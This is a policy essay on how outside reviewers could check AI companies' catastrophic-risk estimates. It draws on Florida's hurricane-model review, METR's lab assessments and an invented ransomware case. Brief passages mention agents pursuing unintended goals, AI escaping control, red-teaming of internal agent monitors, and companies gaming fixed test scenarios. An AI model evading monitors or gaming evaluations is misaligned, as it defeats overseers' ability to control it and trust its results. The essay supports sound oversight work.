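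The White House accord is newer and vaguer. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met the administration's AI task force in early December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under an accord that Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls nonbinding. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors are to "monitor model safety" and that the companies have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. This suggests that the auditors will check procedures. They might also examine risk estimates, but they would need a standard to judge them by.

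The nonprofit evaluator METR has come closest to checking an estimate. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating AI research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would pursue goals their developers did not intend.

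METR's access has since grown. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. OpenAI and each assessor agree on the scope of the assessor's work, which determines whether anyone outside the company tests a safety case's conclusion or only one of the safeguards it relies on.

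Companies had promised little of this in writing. Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, including whether independent experts review the company's risk models and are accountable for their opinions.

| Score for outside validation of risk models | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, G42, xAI |
| 25% | Amazon, Meta, OpenAI |
| 10% | Microsoft |
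| 0% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA |

A score of 50% means that important gaps remain. Anthropic earned its score because it expected security audits to include independent validation of its threat modelling, but its framework did not mention similar validation for its main risk areas. The scores are based on companies' documents rather than their practice, and Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026. SaferAI, which published the study, also develops risk models and helped to write the framework of G42, one of the three top scorers. But it published the reasons for every score, so readers can check the scores.

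### Stating exactly what the estimate covers

To see what a fuller review would involve, suppose a company wants to release a model that is good at hacking. The company estimates that the release would add $260m a year to losses from ransomware, which is below the regulator's limit of $300m. It calculates this figure by multiplying four inputs, as in SaferAI's method.

| | Without the new model | With the new model |
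|---|---|---|
| Criminal gangs | 200 | 220 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 2.5% |
| Loss per success | $2m | $2m |
| Expected loss per year | $400m | $660m |

Reviewers first require the company to state the outcome, period and conditions its estimate covers. The estimate of "$260m a year" leaves unclear whether the losses include lost business as well as ransoms, whether they are American or worldwide, and whether the company has allowed for thieves stealing the model and removing its safeguards. The company clarifies that the figure covers all ransomware losses of American companies in the first 12 months after release, assuming that the safeguards stay in place and nobody steals the model.

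The company must also say what it is comparing the new model with, which here is a world where criminals keep using the AI models they already have. Stelling and colleagues point out that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. If five companies in turn each added $260m to existing losses, each would be within the limit, but losses would rise by $1.3bn in total. The company should therefore also report the total increase over a fixed baseline, such as losses before criminals had useful AI.

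### Fixed scenarios and fragile inputs

Next, the company answers a set of, say, 20 test scenarios written by the reviewers, much as Florida's vendors all run the same 300 hurricanes. Each scenario specifies the attackers' skills and budget, the victim's defences and the time available. The company estimates the chance of success and the likely loss, with and without the company's AI model. Rival developers and independent researchers answer the same questions. Reviewers can then see whether two estimators disagree about what would happen in an attack or about how often attacks will occur. They can also look for illogical answers, such as a lower chance of success for a more skilled gang.

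The company answers the first 19 scenarios but not the last, in which a gang uses the model to find a flaw in software that thousands of companies share and attacks them all in one weekend. The company's calculation can't produce such a loss because it treats every attack as a separate event. Suppose the reviewers think such an attack would cost $50bn and that the new model would raise its annual probability from 0.5% to 1%. That increase would add $250m a year to the expected loss, almost as much as the company's whole estimate. The reviewers' probabilities are also judgements, and the company may dispute them, but it can't leave the scenario out.

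In the sensitivity analysis, the company reports how far each input would have to move to change the conclusion. The added loss reaches $300m if the success rate is 2.65% instead of 2.5%, a difference too small to measure. The company must also vary inputs together, since a more capable model could increase both the number of attempts and the success rate. If both were 10% higher than it assumed, the added loss would be $399m. The company meets this standard because it discloses these results, from which reviewers can see that they should concentrate on the success rate.

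### How the company used its experts

The 2.5% success rate came from six cybersecurity experts, who answered 2.0%, 2.1%, 2.4%, 2.6%, 4.5% and 5.0%. The company must disclose how it chose and questioned them and how it combined their answers, for the same reasons that applied to RMS's hurricane panels.

This disclosure shows that the company used the median. The mean is 3.1%, which gives an added loss of $418m. The mean is better here because an expected loss is an average. If the six experts are equally likely to be right, and their answers don't affect the other inputs, the average of the six losses their answers imply equals the loss at 3.1%. A median would be suitable for other purposes, for example describing what a typical expert believes.

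The reviewers still need to see the evidence behind the two high answers to know whether those answers came from better information or from a misunderstanding.

### A specialist team with confidential access

A small team of specialists therefore works inside the company, as Florida's Professional Team does at a vendor's offices. It needs the calculation, the test records, the experts' written reasons and the model itself, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. The EU's code already provides for outside evaluators to have this kind of access when they test models. The team would also need to see the company's internal criticism of the estimate, as METR did at Anthropic. If the team had its own risk model, like Florida's public hurricane model, it could change an assumption and measure the effect for itself.

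The team reruns the company's calculation and gets the same $260m. It then reads the experts' reasons and finds that the two with high estimates, who averaged 4.75%, had seen a confidential test in which the model found a serious flaw in a widely used backup program. The other four, who averaged about 2.3%, hadn't seen it. If all six had seen the test and agreed with the first two, the added loss would have been $854m. The company has to show all six the test and ask for their estimates again.

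The reviewers publish a finding on each standard.

| Standard | Finding | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, period and conditions | Met after correction | $260m |
| Fixed scenarios | Not met: no answer for an attack on shared software | $510m if included |
| Sensitivity analysis | Met | Reaches the limit at a 2.65% success rate |
| Use of experts | Not met: median used for an expected loss | $418m with the mean |
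| Evidence and calculation | Not met: four experts lacked a relevant test | Up to $854m |

The estimate fails. Using the mean and including the missing scenario gives $668m, more than twice the limit. The model might still be safe enough with different safeguards or with access limited to vetted customers. The company can make such changes and submit a new estimate.

The company should have no power to block the findings. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contained a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The EU's code goes some way towards preventing such interference, as it normally lets a company delay an evaluator's publication by at most 30 business days.

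### Later changes and expiry

Florida suspends a hurricane model if an unreported difference changes losses by more than 1% in any ZIP code. A 1% threshold would be impractical for AI, where estimates are much less precise and companies update their models often. A better trigger is any change that affects a stated condition or could push the estimate over the limit. Under the EU's code, a company must say in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasons for going ahead. In the invented case, these might include theft of the model, a new tool that lets it work longer without supervision, or a rise in the success rate of real attacks above 2.65%.

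The public also needs to know whether a review still applies to the document it describes. METR's updated review covered changes that Anthropic was expected to make to its public report, and METR promised another update if differences in the final wording materially affected its opinions. A regulator could require such updates and make the company delay a planned change until the reviewers had responded.

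The finding should expire even without any reported change. A hurricane model accepted in July 2027 can keep that status until November 2029. With the four-month doubling time that Trout and colleagues report, the length of task AI agents can complete alone would grow 128-fold over those 28 months. An AI model already on sale may not improve that much, but criminals will learn to use it better and connect it to new tools. Six months would be a more sensible limit, though task length would still nearly triple in that time. It also matches the code's schedule for updating reports.

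### Making the review fast enough

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology will make its last decisions on models about 21 months after adopting its current standards. At the rate Trout and colleagues report, the length of tasks AI agents can complete would increase almost fortyfold over that period. A review on the same schedule would assess AI models that companies had already replaced.

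An AI review could avoid most of Florida's delay. The Commission gives vendors a year to adapt to new standards before they submit, and the review takes another six to nine months. An AI review could keep its rules on documentation and experts the same for two years, while reviewers added new attack scenarios as they learned of them. A permanent team could also start work while a company was still training its model, leaving only the final tests and answers for the end.

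Eight weeks for that final stage seems possible. METR's pilot had a one-month assessment window for four companies, and under the EU's code, 20 business days is enough for most model evaluations. But reviewing an estimate takes longer than testing a model when, as in the example, a company has to question its experts again. A regulator could let the company release the model to a few vetted users in the meantime.

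The review should also begin before release, because some dangers arise while only the company's staff are using a model. METR's pilot dealt with this internal use, and California's law requires companies to cover it in their frameworks.

### Details that could help an attacker

Florida discusses vendors' trade secrets in closed meetings. Reviewers of AI risk estimates would also have to protect trade secrets, as well as information that could help someone cause a disaster. Murray and colleagues note that a good risk model can reveal the bottlenecks in an attack, the steps where help from AI makes the most difference. Defenders need this information to guard against those steps, but it would also be useful to a terrorist group.

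The risk of publishing details varies by subject. A reviewer can safely publish the average cost of a ransomware attack, but not an unfixed flaw in a backup program. For biological weapons, even naming the step at which most attempts fail might be dangerous. Some information about methods is already public, though. Stelling and colleagues praise xAI for publishing a five-step outline of how someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, the only such risk model in the 12 frameworks.

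A company can also use secrecy to hide something embarrassing, so the reviewers, rather than the company, should decide what is too dangerous to publish and give a general reason for each omission. METR's pilot report states that, except where it says otherwise, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, so readers know whether the material they can't see would have mattered.

In the invented case, the reviewers could write that two of the six experts had seen a relevant test, that their estimates were about twice as high as those of the other four, and that the company must show the test to those four. This would explain the failure without identifying the program. The reviewers would send the full finding to the regulator, and a second team with the same access could check it if the company appealed.

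A company that knew all 20 fixed scenarios in advance could train its model to refuse those particular attacks and leave similar ones possible. To reduce this risk, reviewers could publish half as examples and keep the rest secret until the company had answered them. Independent researchers would have to accept the same confidentiality rules to take part, which would exclude some useful critics.

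### Finding and choosing reviewers

Suppose six companies each release three major models a year, and each review takes five people eight weeks. The reviews would take 720 person-weeks a year, or about 16 full-time specialists. That number looks manageable, given that Florida's Professional Team has 11 members. It would be harder to find people who understand AI, cybersecurity, biology or statistics well enough and don't already work for the companies.

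Governments have to compete with those companies for staff. The experts who led drafting of the EU code's safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and copying Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff well above normal government rates. Trout and colleagues suggest accreditation programmes for private auditors. Accreditation could enlarge the pool, but the accreditors would first need to know what a good review looks like.

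Companies can also use the shortage of qualified evaluators as an excuse to skip the review. Under the EU's code, a company that searches early for a qualified evaluator and finds none can go ahead without one, as long as it considers the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. One way to meet the search requirement is a public call lasting 20 business days. A stricter rule would let the regulator supply a reviewer or delay the release.

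A company that picks and pays its own reviewer can favour one with a reputation for leniency, even if nobody acts dishonestly. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every company and assign review teams itself. It should also rotate the teams, because if one organisation reviewed the whole industry, a flaw in its methods would affect every finding. METR now has roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

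### Keeping a pass from sounding like a guarantee

Florida calls a hurricane model "accurate" if it meets the standards, and AI companies would have even more reason to advertise that their risk estimates had passed a similar review. But as the earlier example of two assessors showed, estimates of 0.1% and 9.9% for the same risk could both pass.

The reviewers can reduce this danger by publishing their findings on each standard without an overall label such as "accepted". They can also publish every estimator's answers to the fixed scenarios side by side, a comparison that Florida leaves to outsiders. A reader would then see that the 0.1% came from an estimator who gave safeguards a 90% chance of stopping a dangerous system, while another gave them 60%.

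A regulator still has to allow or refuse the release, so some people will treat its permission as proof of safety whatever the reviewers write. Separating the review from the release decision would help. The reviewers would report how well the company had supported its estimate, and the regulator would explain why it found the remaining risk acceptable.

### Limits and estimates made to fit them

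The $300m limit in the example is a risk threshold, the most risk that a regulator or company will accept. Stelling and colleagues suggest expressing such limits as a probability and an amount of harm, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500m in economic damage. None of the 12 companies had done so. In its framework, OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not specify how likely such harm would have to be for the company to refuse to proceed.

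Most companies set thresholds for capabilities rather than for risk. Capability thresholds are easier to test, but Murray and colleagues object that capabilities are only the source of a risk. The same hacking skill is more dangerous when there are many criminals and poor defences. A risk threshold takes these conditions into account, and it lets a regulator compare AI with other hazards.

However, it also gives the company a number to aim for. Suppose the company's honest estimate of the added loss is $418m. If it lowers each of the four inputs in the "with the new model" column by 5%, the added loss falls to $267m, well under the limit. A reviewer would struggle to object to any one of these changes, because the evidence for each input is far too imprecise to rule out a 5% difference.

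Reviewers could make this harder in several ways. They could set the inputs that public data can determine, such as the average loss per attack, and require the company to record its method before it sees the test results. Over several years, they could look for a suspicious cluster of estimates just below the limit. They could also attach smaller consequences to several thresholds, perhaps restricting access above $150m and forbidding release above $300m, so that a company would gain less by getting under any one of them.

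Reviewers could also adjust a company's estimates for the accuracy of its past ones. The EU's code requires a safety margin that reflects how accurate similar assessments have been. In the example, the company expects 330 successful attacks in the first year. If 500 occurred and no other change explained the excess, reviewers could multiply its next forecast of attacks by about 1.5. This would penalize low estimates later on, but it works only for harms that happen often enough to count.

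Capability thresholds have a similar weakness, since a company can avoid crossing one by testing its model half-heartedly. The company would still have an interest in passing even if the decision did not depend on a numerical risk estimate.

### Numbers or a safety case

For some risks, a reviewer might learn more from a good argument than from a number. Ransomware estimates can start from a baseline of past attacks, but no one has a comparable record of AI systems escaping human control. If a company asked six experts for the probability of such an escape and averaged their answers to 0.3%, the precision of that figure might lead people to trust it more than the experts' reasons justify.

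A safety case starts with the reasons for believing that a model is safe. Stelling and colleagues describe three common types of argument: that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it is unlikely to try. A critic can challenge any claim in the argument without first agreeing on a probability. For example, METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. This is valuable evidence for judging a claim that monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent.

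Adding numbers to a safety case also shows how certain each claim must be. If the conclusion depends on ten independent claims and each is 99% certain, the chance that all ten are true is only about 90%. To be 99.9% sure of the conclusion, the company would need to be about 99.99% sure of each claim, and few claims about new technology deserve that much confidence.

Murray and colleagues defend using numbers because words such as "significantly" are very hard to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, it clearly needs revision. A company and a regulator can also agree that a risk is "very low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in a million. Leaving the numbers out of a chain of ten claims makes its weakness harder to see without making the chain any stronger.

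Murray and colleagues believe their ranges and repeated simulations can still support confident overall conclusions. This is plausible for common attacks, where real data can inform the ranges. But a simulation includes only the uncertainty that someone has put into it, so it would not have revealed the missing attack on shared software.

The two approaches can work together, because the results of a risk model can serve as evidence in a safety case. A review could require full numerical estimates for harms such as ransomware, and a safety case for loss of control. The company and the reviewers would each state how likely each main claim in the safety case is to be wrong. If the company put the chance that its monitoring would fail at 1% and the reviewers put it at 20%, they could agree on a test of the monitoring before arguing about the overall risk.
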